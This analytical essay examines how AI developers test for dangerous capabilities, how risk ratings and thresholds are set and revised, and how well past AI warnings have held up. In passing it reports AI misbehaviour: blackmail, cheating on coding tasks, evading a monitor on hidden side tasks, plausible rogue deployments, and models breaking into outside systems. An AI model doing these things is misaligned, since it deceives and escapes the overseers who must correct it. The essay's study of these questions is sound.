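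Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, had been far enough below the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections that Anthropic could rule out the need for them. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but "could not rule out the need", so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and kept Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same period, at ASL-2.

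A failed rule-out is different from a finding of danger. If ability could be measured on a scale of 0 to 100, with danger beginning at 60, each test would give a range in which the true ability probably lies.

| Range from the test | Can the developer rule out danger? | Has the developer found danger? |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55 | Yes | No |
| 55 to 65 | No | No |
| 65 to 75 | No | Yes |

Opus 4 was in the middle row. To dispute Anthropic's statement, a critic would have had to show that the existing evidence ruled out the ability. Showing that nobody had built a weapon with Opus 4 would not have been enough, and neither would a later test that put the model at 58. Such a test would mean that the protections had been unnecessary, but Anthropic still could not have known this in May 2025.

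Anthropic announced that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model was below the threshold. More than a year later, it still had trouble telling whether its models were above or below such a threshold. CB-1, the current threshold for known weapons, has nearly the same wording as the old one. In the body of the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing it, and that the test results show Mythos 5.1 "may" cross it. But in the executive summary, Anthropic writes that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Someone who reads only the summary will think the tests confirmed these capabilities, when Anthropic had only failed to rule them out.

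The hesitation comes from mixed test results. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while the average expert scored 0.22. But in a test of whether it could evade the checks that companies run on DNA orders, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this test is a meaningful proxy and plans to drop it.

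### Who has to prove what

A developer can presume that a model is safe until tests show otherwise, or that it is dangerous until tests show otherwise. Suppose again that danger begins at a true ability of 60, that test results have a standard deviation of about 5 points around the true ability, and that the developer wants 95% confidence. A result below about 52 rules out danger, and a result above about 68 shows it. The table gives the chance, under each presumption, of treating a safe model with a true ability of 58 as dangerous, and of treating a dangerous model with a true ability of 62 as safe.

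| Rule | Unneeded safeguards for the safe model | No safeguards for the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Apply safeguards unless the test rules out danger | 89% | 2% |
| Apply safeguards only if the test shows danger | 2% | 89% |

Requiring evidence that a model is safe, rather than evidence that it is dangerous, reduces missed alarms but leads to more unneeded safeguards. If a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, this precautionary rule is better whenever a missed alarm does more harm than a set of unneeded safeguards, which seems likely for biological weapons. Still, Anthropic's safeguards include *classifiers*, separate models that watch conversations and block dangerous ones, and these also block some legitimate work. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers are more likely to do so than those of Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker cyber abilities.

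A more precise test can reduce both errors. Under the precautionary rule, a safe model with a true ability of 50 has a 36% chance of getting unnecessary safeguards. If the typical error falls from 5 points to 2.5, that chance falls to about 1%. But for the safe model at 58, the chance falls only from 89% to 80%, because the model is close to the line.

A precautionary rule also becomes less informative as models improve. If developers can't rule out danger from any new model, saying so about the latest one gives outsiders almost no information about how it compares with the others. The safeguards may still be worthwhile, but the announcement no longer works as a warning.

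Anthropic makes the burden of proof clearer for some dangers than for others. When it tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, the score fell in the range associated with the higher of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those are fair reasons to doubt that the model crossed the threshold, but it may have done so, and readers cannot tell from "inconclusive" whether the company will act as if it had.

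### When models outgrow the tests

A test can rule out danger only while models fail it. Anthropic has had this problem with its threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated progress in the field. Anthropic used to give models a set of research tasks. A poor score would show that a model could not replace the staff, but even a perfect score would leave the question open. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of these tasks, and the company did not run them for Mythos 5.1.

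Anthropic's newer test, CoBench, places a model at an earlier point in the company's records and has it diagnose problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its staff would score at least 85%. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, scored 62.8%, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. If Anthropic is right about the 85%, neither model can replace its staff. But no model has ever been able to do so, which means nobody has been able to check that figure against a real case.

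METR assessed Mythos 5.1 separately over ten business days, using its own tests and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. The model was impressive at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task with a clear numerical goal, but it was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This result supports Anthropic's verdict, but METR said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

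### From thresholds to levels of risk

By early 2026 the yes-or-no approach was becoming hard to apply. On February 10, Anthropic declared that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's research threshold, but added a caveat about how confidently anyone could rule this out. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3. AiNews reported that over the previous two years the company had become less certain about when a model crosses a threshold.

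Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's models, including those it uses only internally, and considers safeguards as well as abilities. For each threat, Anthropic rates both the risk that its own systems add and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The thresholds remain, but crossing one is no longer enough to establish that a model is dangerous, because Anthropic can conclude that the model's safeguards keep the risk low.

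The ratings have moved during 2026, mostly upwards.

| Threat | February | April (Mythos Preview) | August to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Threshold not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model | Low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
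| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | CB-2 not crossed |

In August, Anthropic also corrected one of these ratings, raising its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". Its biological classifiers had not been running on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February rating was wrong about conditions at the time, and Anthropic could discover the mistake without waiting for an attack. The engineers at Fern Hollow made the same kind of error in their calculations, but nobody found it before the bridge fell.

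METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support another February rating, "very low" for automated research. The rating may still be correct, but METR's finding gives readers a reason to trust it less.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI welcome the greater transparency, note that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the new policy is built on flexibility and that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on.

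That objection has some force, because a threshold works as a check only if it stays fixed. thezvi notes that Anthropic has narrowed the definition of CB-2 to replacing scarce experts, which leaves out other ways a model might help create a new weapon. A developer may have good reasons to change a definition, but if it does so when a model is close to the threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient. Risk levels are even easier to adjust, since they have no threshold for a model to cross.

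### What "low" means

Anthropic announced version 3 with a promise of reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but it rates the risks in words rather than numbers. The August report defines the risk from misalignment as the total catastrophic harm expected from a model's misaligned behaviour after safeguards. This total is the sum, over each kind of misalignment, of the probability that it occurs times the harm it would cause times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The formula is sound, and thezvi accepts it as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its parts.

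Anthropic gives its estimates in words. It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undetected misalignment affecting most of its behaviour, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a resulting catastrophe. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 80%, which leaves a 0.2% chance of unprevented harm. Another could just as reasonably take them to mean 5% and 60%, which leaves a 2% chance, ten times as high.

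In both the February report and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives priority to misaligned actions that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by about half or more. It doesn't state a starting likelihood, so an increase of half could mean a rise from 1% to 1.5% or from 20% to 30%.

The ratings in the August report describe Anthropic's models and safeguards as they stood on July 15, 2026. The next report is a natural end point for the assessment, just as the next inspection is for a bridge. The harm has no deadline, because the threat includes actions by today's models that make a catastrophe more likely years later.

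A claim that risk is low has the same weakness as a warning that states no minimum hazard, because almost any estimate of the risk fits the word "low." Someone who offers reassurance has to name an upper bound that could turn out to be wrong, such as "below 1% over the next six months."

Anthropic changed its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low." It believed that its arguments probably still supported "very low," but it had become less sure of them. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the arguments are sound and 5% if they are not. If the company's confidence in them falls from 99% to 90%, its overall estimate of the risk rises from about 0.15% to 0.59%, even though the models have not changed. Readers therefore cannot tell from the rating alone whether the company found more evidence of danger or became less confident in its evidence of safety.

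### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model reaches *High* if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before releasing it. It reaches *Critical* if it could open up new routes, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development. In biology, High roughly corresponds to Anthropic's CB-1, since both are about helping people with basic training make known weapons, while Critical and CB-2 are both about new weapons.

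OpenAI has also acted when it could not rule out danger. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. A year later it was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic reasoned the same way about Opus 4. But delaying a release costs a company more than adding classifiers, so OpenAI had a stronger incentive to find that Astra was safe.

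Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and its Frontier Safety Framework provides for tests that raise an alert before a model reaches one. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyberattacks but did not reach the level, and the company planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards in response. Anthropic decided to tighten safeguards on models below CB-2, which has a similar effect, but it made the decision model by model. It reports that Mythos 5.1 is in the lower of two cybersecurity tiers and "getting closer" to the upper one.

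To set an early-warning line, a developer has to forecast how fast abilities will grow, but not when harm will come. Anyone can check that forecast within months. The line has to be far enough below the danger level for the developer to act in time. If models gain 3 points a month on the imaginary scale, the developer tests them every three months and new safeguards take two months to build, the line should be at least 15 points below the danger level, with a further allowance for errors in the tests. If progress doubles in speed, the gap has to double too.

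### Which error rates developers have published

Developers have published error figures for some parts of this procedure but apparently none for the verdict. Anthropic reports a 95% interval of 158 to 169 for Mythos 5.1 on the company's general index of ability. It also reports that the model completed a hidden side task without alerting the monitoring system 22% of the time in one setting and 13.9% in another. These figures help in judging the index and the monitor, but they do not give the chance that a model declared below CB-2 is really above it.

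Some parts of a safety assessment have no figures. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked the training tasks for flaws that might teach the model bad behaviour. Anthropic says it has not measured how well this check works and knows that some flawed tasks got through. Outsiders often cannot supply the missing measurements. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that several of the models' strongest benchmark results depended on internal methods or computing budgets that others could not reproduce. It found similar practices across the industry, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google on some points.

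Real failures provide a little evidence about how well oversight works. Anthropic argues that it would probably notice seriously misaligned behaviour. thezvi replies that the company ran 141,006 tests in which models had unintended access to the internet, and noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. This shows that Anthropic's oversight can miss something large, but not how often it misses problems, because nobody knows how many others there were to find.

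Statisticians could measure how often bubble tests gave false alarms because they could generate prices they knew contained no bubble. AI evaluators could test their expert panels in a similar way. Without telling the panel, they could have a world-leading specialist answer some questions in place of the model, and a much weaker model answer others. If the panel scored the specialist below 4 in three sessions out of ten, its miss rate would be about 30%. No expert has yet given a model a 4, and without such a trial nobody can tell how much of that is due to the models and how much to the way the experts use the scale.

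## Whether undated warnings about AI can be tested, and how past ones turned out

Developers can test the models they have, but the most serious warnings concern systems that nobody has built. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have made their warning untestable. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate all valuable work, so they have a stake in the answer. They say a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should also predict something about the models that come before superintelligence, though they don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory that predicts nothing about earlier systems "functionally unfalsifiable".

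Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch a model plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this proves little, because developers repeatedly trained the models until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be hiding a plan to poison everyone. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have long experience of colleagues who bring cookies, and nobody has rewarded the colleague thousands of times for appearing generous.

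Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by existing models, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and take them as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are things humans do too, and that such episodes are rare. S.K., a blogger who answered their essay line by line, brings up GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, which is harder to call human, and adds that human drives would be little comfort, given what some humans have done.

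If the blackmail is evidence for the theory, its absence would have been evidence against it. Suppose such behaviour has a 10% chance of appearing in a given test if the theory is true, and a 1% chance if the rival theory is true. Seeing it then multiplies the odds on the theory by ten, while not seeing it multiplies them by about 0.91. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore reasonably treat a lapse as stronger evidence than good behaviour, because training is better at hiding bad motives than at making a model appear to have them. But good behaviour is still some evidence against the theory, and the evidence from many clean tests would add up.

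### Replies to the objection

It is also hard to test the optimistic view that superintelligence will be safe because developers will fix each fault as it appears. Both optimists and pessimists expect today's models to behave well most of the time. They disagree mainly about what will happen once a model can overpower its makers, so good behavior now is little evidence for either view over the other. Barnett and colleagues can say that repeated testing and repair made cars, planes and electricity safer, and made OpenAI's models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. That is evidence that the method works on systems too weak to resist it.

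A claim can be true even if it is hard to check. If nobody can now test the statement that superintelligence would kill everyone, nobody can test its denial either, and one of the two is correct. In the online discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, David Manheim (2026) objected that the essay treats empirical evidence as the only kind that counts. Another commenter, nonn, argued that if a person can work out how a future model might deceive its trainers, that is a reason for concern even though no current model could carry out the plan.

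Manheim and nonn are right that arguments are evidence, but how strongly an argument supports its conclusion depends on how likely its premises are. The Lawfare reviewer found three questions that the book leaves open. A reader who gives the pessimistic answer to each a 90% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion about a 73% chance. A warning that can't be tested may still be true, but the lack of a test is a good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of it.

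A person who understands a process well enough to be sure how it will end can usually name something to look for before then. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that endings are sometimes easier to predict than the steps towards them, as in their ice cube example, but even an ice cube shrinks before it disappears. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to strike the Earth can say where it should appear in the sky next month.

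Evidence for or against undated warnings about AI would come from models that can resist control in some circumstances but not others. S.K. argues that no existing model could survive on its own or take over, so even a model with those goals would gain nothing by trying. Barnett and colleagues instead expect a long middle period in which AIs resemble Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not conquer the world. They expect developers to spot and correct problems during those years. METR found that agents inside four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment in early 2026, which suggests that this period may have begun.

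Both sides could now say in advance what they expect to happen. Yudkowsky has said that companies have a decent chance of controlling the delusions that chatbots encourage in some users, using patches that push the weirdness "further from view". That prediction is compatible with the patches either working or failing. He could make it testable by adding that the weirdness should return in settings the patches did not cover, and at what rate. Barnett and colleagues could predict instead that a fix made in one generation of models will mostly hold in the next.

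Their dispute about evolution can also be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which produced creatures with tastes that nobody could have foreseen. Barnett and colleagues object that selection acts only on the genome, while training adjusts every parameter in the network, so developers get much closer to what they train for. nonn replies that developers do adjust every parameter, but by a rule simple enough to fit in a genome, and that having access to the parameters doesn't mean controlling them. Researchers can train models towards a stated aim and measure how often they depart from it in unfamiliar situations. The result would not settle what a superintelligence would do, but it would be evidence against one side.

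### Can anyone trust a probability of extinction?

Attaching a probability to a warning does not by itself make it testable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Another is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but nobody has such a theory of technology and politics. The third is to rely on personal judgement, which differs enormously between forecasters.

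Narayanan and Kapoor take their main example from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and spent months trying to persuade each other.

| Group | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

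Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions can't show policymakers whether that forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true chance of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. Both scores are standard ways to grade probabilities.

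Those figures are so large partly because the imagined forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small gap in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true chance below 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event that rare. Exaggeration can therefore be detected in principle where there are many rare events to forecast. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested on many such events, and success in forecasting floods or coups may not carry over to them. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds, though the figure of a trillion forecasts overstates the difficulty.

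In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends putting numbers on AI risk. Hickman argues that everyone who discusses AI policy relies on some estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, rely on one when they say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk. Writing the estimate down lets other people see what it is and how the person's view would change with events. The second may be more useful than the estimate itself.

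Hickman imagines two people who disagree about how likely extinction is. The sceptic puts the chance at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The worried person puts extinction at 10% and the attack at 80%, and would raise the extinction estimate only to 10.2% if the attack happened. Their estimates would change by such different amounts because they see the world so differently.

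The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, already gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total of one in a million. Hickman describes the change as tenfold, and a tenfold rise would have been consistent. The error somewhat supports the use of numbers, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said only "very unlikely".

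Hickman also describes Metaculus forecasts of whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion. Over the same weeks, Foreign Policy published an article suggesting that Russia would probably not attack, and Al Jazeera published one stating that it would not. This example supports forecasting, but it is a single success on a question that events settled within months. In the extinction tournament, few people changed their minds even though the organisers paid them to persuade one another.

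Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the strongest case against using extinction probabilities to set budgets. Both survival and extinction are consistent with a 30% estimate of extinction, and governments already prepare for pandemics without agreeing on how likely the next one is. They fund several approaches at once and set limits on observable harms. The essay recommends doing the same for AI and testing narrower claims, such as that a particular kind of training makes models deceptive or that models above some level of ability resist correction.

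Both sides have a point. Stating a minimum level of risk makes a warning clear enough to debate and to check for consistency, but it isn't evidence that the risk is that high. A government should ask a warner for the number and, separately, for what supports it.

Claims about what a model can do now are the easiest to test, because anyone with access can check whether it exploits software flaws or helps a novice in a laboratory. A claim about the next few generations is testable too, but only if the person making it says beforehand what those models should do. The claim that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone can't be confirmed directly, because no one would survive to see the result. People can only judge it by its premises and by how well its supporters predict what earlier models will do.

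### The record

A warning can turn out in four ways: it comes true, it proves to be a false alarm, people avert the harm by acting on it, or there isn't yet enough evidence to tell. Several well-known warnings fit more than one of these categories, because the people who issued them were right about what a model could do but wrong, or not yet right, about the harm.

| Warning | Ability or condition | Harm |
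|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Borne out | False alarm for this model |
| Pause letter (2023) | Largely borne out | Undecided |
| Models above 10^23 operations (2023) | False alarm at the lower end | False alarm at the lower end |
| Biological declarations (2025) | Undecided | Undecided |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Borne out for exploiting flaws | Undecided |

None of the five is a clear case of averted harm, perhaps because nobody averted any, or because averted harm is hard to see.

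**GPT-2.** In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text, but released only the smallest of its four versions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* reported that the company feared people would misuse the larger ones. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explained that releasing the model in stages left time to study the risks at each size. In August, the company's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) said that signs of malicious use could still change its plan to publish the largest version.

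OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in November. It reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that people surveyed by Cornell researchers rated the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

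OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do. Delaying the full model probably did not prevent serious harm. If it had, the harm should have followed once anyone could download the model, but GPT-2 never became known as a tool for mass deception. Willison (2024) pointed out in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 a person could train a model of its class for about $20. On the evidence so far, the danger OpenAI feared did not exist at GPT-2's level of ability. The warning was a false alarm that did little harm, and OpenAI had called the danger a concern, not a certainty. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned the fanfare.

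Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had wanted to set a precedent for handling more powerful systems. Looking back on the episode five years later, when he was at Anthropic, he wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had made "some very confident claims" about safety and policy (Clark, 2024, *Import AI 375*). In a passage that Willison quotes, he wrote that well-founded forecasts of AI risks do eventually come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. He compared them to traders who are right about a market but go bankrupt waiting to be proved right.

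Clark's remark sets a low standard for warners, because a forecast that only has to come true "at some point" can hardly fail. He is more cautious about policy. In the extracts in *GPT2, Five Years On*, he prefers a few measures that would be good in any future, such as government tracking of what AI systems can do, to policies that confidently assume one view of the risk. He worries that governments seldom give back powers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are far more sceptical about extinction, also recommend policies that would help across a wide range of risk levels.

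**The pause letter.** In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories said developers were racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". No such pause took place, and AI has not caused a global catastrophe since.

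The signatories gave no date for a catastrophe and did not claim that the next model would cause one. Their claims about the present have held up fairly well, given how often developers have since been surprised by their own models, as Anthropic was when its models broke into other organizations' systems. It is still unclear whether a pause would have made anyone safer.

People who cite the letter as a failed prophecy are confusing a call for precaution with a prediction. A precaution that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion disaster with a 5% chance of happening is worth taking, even though nineteen times out of twenty the disaster would not have happened anyway. But the precaution in this example is worth the money only if the chance of disaster is above 2%. Anyone who recommends it because of the money it would save implies that the risk is at least that high, and critics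 can fairly ask why they think so.

In a 2023 report, the nonprofit Future Society said that models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 arithmetic operations might threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. It recommended outside audits and wanted developers to halt or withdraw any such model they could not show to be "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released Llama 2 70B, which is in the lower part of this range, for anyone to download.

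At the lower end of the range, this was a false alarm. Several years have passed without the harm, and METR judged that even the far stronger agents of early 2026 lacked the means to set up a highly robust rogue deployment, so a model like Llama 2 could hardly have threatened humanity, even if it had been badly misaligned. The Future Society drew the line too low, and it could have tested that line in 2023 by examining models that already existed. At the upper end, the question is more open.

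When Anthropic and OpenAI tightened safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, both said they could not rule out the danger, without claiming to have shown it. Hong and colleagues later ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

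The trial is the best evidence available on novices because it measured people's hands-on work rather than a model's knowledge. It counts against the fear that those models could already make a beginner competent in the laboratory. But it was too small to exclude a moderate effect. If its 153 participants were split equally between the two groups and 10% of unaided novices would have succeeded, it would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting a doubling to 20%. Anthropic's threshold also concerned people with basic scientific training, who might use a model's advice better than novices.

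The trial makes it more likely that the safeguards were unnecessary for the least skilled users of the models of that time, though it does not show that the companies' statements were wrong. It provides no evidence about experts or about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to release it to the public, citing a large increase in its ability to hack. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access to the model so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Anthropic's claim was about a present ability, so outsiders could start checking it straight away.

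Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic's warning was therefore right about exploiting flaws but unproven about finding them. If other developers had kept to the old trend, they would have reached the same level by about November, so restricting Mythos could give defenders more time but could not stop the ability from spreading. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

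Attacks then increased. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is almost eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published a figure.

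Anthropic had warned about what a model with Mythos Preview's abilities could do, but the British agency described attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, so these attacks don't show that the warning came true. The attackers' methods were familiar but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the agency judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

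The timing also points away from Mythos Preview. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights can be downloaded, were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The open models that attackers had in September were therefore roughly as capable as the closed models of February or March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The resold access is harder to judge because some of it may have been to newer models.

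The rise in attacks supports the broad claim that AI makes hacking easier and more common. It only weakly supports the narrower claim that models able to exploit flaws as well as Mythos Preview would cause serious harm if anyone could use them. It also does not show that the restriction failed, since the open models came from other developers. Project Glasswing may have prevented worse attacks by getting flaws repaired in time, but showing this would require finding flaws repaired through the programme that attackers would probably have used otherwise. Investigators could better test the narrower claim by establishing which models attackers used and how many attacks relied on previously unknown flaws.

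### The charge of crying wolf

The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said at a conference in December 2024 that people were starting to discount the warnings, because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world hadn't ended. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who is worried about extinction from AI, read several articles claiming that past warnings had failed. She found that none of them cited a specific prediction of catastrophe that events had since disproved. She then asked on Twitter for examples.

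Nobody sent her an example that met her standard. People offered the GPT-2 episode, the Future Society's threshold and an accusation against the protest group StopAI. The group had allegedly said on its website that any model above 10^23 operations risked sudden extinction, then removed the statement. She could not verify the accusation. She concluded that some campaigners had proposed rules for models too weak to need them, but that the movement as a whole had not cried wolf.

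Her search had obvious limits, most of which she acknowledged. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and her followers mostly shared her views. She also counted only specific predictions that had already failed. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give dates, so his warnings could not have counted as failed predictions whatever happened. The lack of failed predictions is partly a sign of restraint and partly a result of how few people made predictions that could fail.

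Unlike most people who give undated warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse has set a deadline for her own side. She thinks it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years, by about 2035.

She also checked the common claim that people have always expected new technology to end the world. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers protested after overhead electric wires killed people, but she found no sign that experts of the time feared for the human race. In 2008 a man sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists agreed that there was no danger. Experts disagree about AI, and many share the warning, so the history of popular panics is a poor guide to whether it is right, although many specialists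 can make the same mistake.

False alarms may still make people stop listening to warners, even when the warnings were reasonable. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost much more. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. People made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare. Slightly reducing false alarms had no significant effect on whether people followed the advice. Telling people the probability of a freeze made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

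The volunteers in the experiment learned the next morning whether it had frozen, and they had many chances to learn how far to trust the advice. Someone deciding whether to believe a warning about AI has far fewer chances and may wait years for the outcome. Still, people who warn about AI have a practical reason to state a probability, because the volunteers who saw one were more willing to act on a warning that might prove unnecessary.

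## Scoring claims about when harm will come

A forecast of a 30% chance of frost is not necessarily wrong if frost comes. To judge a forecaster over many nights, people use a *scoring rule*, which turns each forecast and its outcome into a number, and then average the numbers.

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast of frost scores 0.49 if frost comes and 0.09 if it does not. The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. The same forecast scores −1.20 if frost comes and −0.36 if it does not.

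Both rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. They are also *strictly proper*, because every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in the standard account, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of harm is 30% but is tempted to say 10% to avoid sounding alarmist. The table gives the average score she should expect from each report under these two rules and under one that is not proper, the plain gap between forecast and outcome.

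| Report | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Plain gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, her real belief | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |

Under the plain gap she does better by shading her forecast, and she would do best of all by saying 0%.

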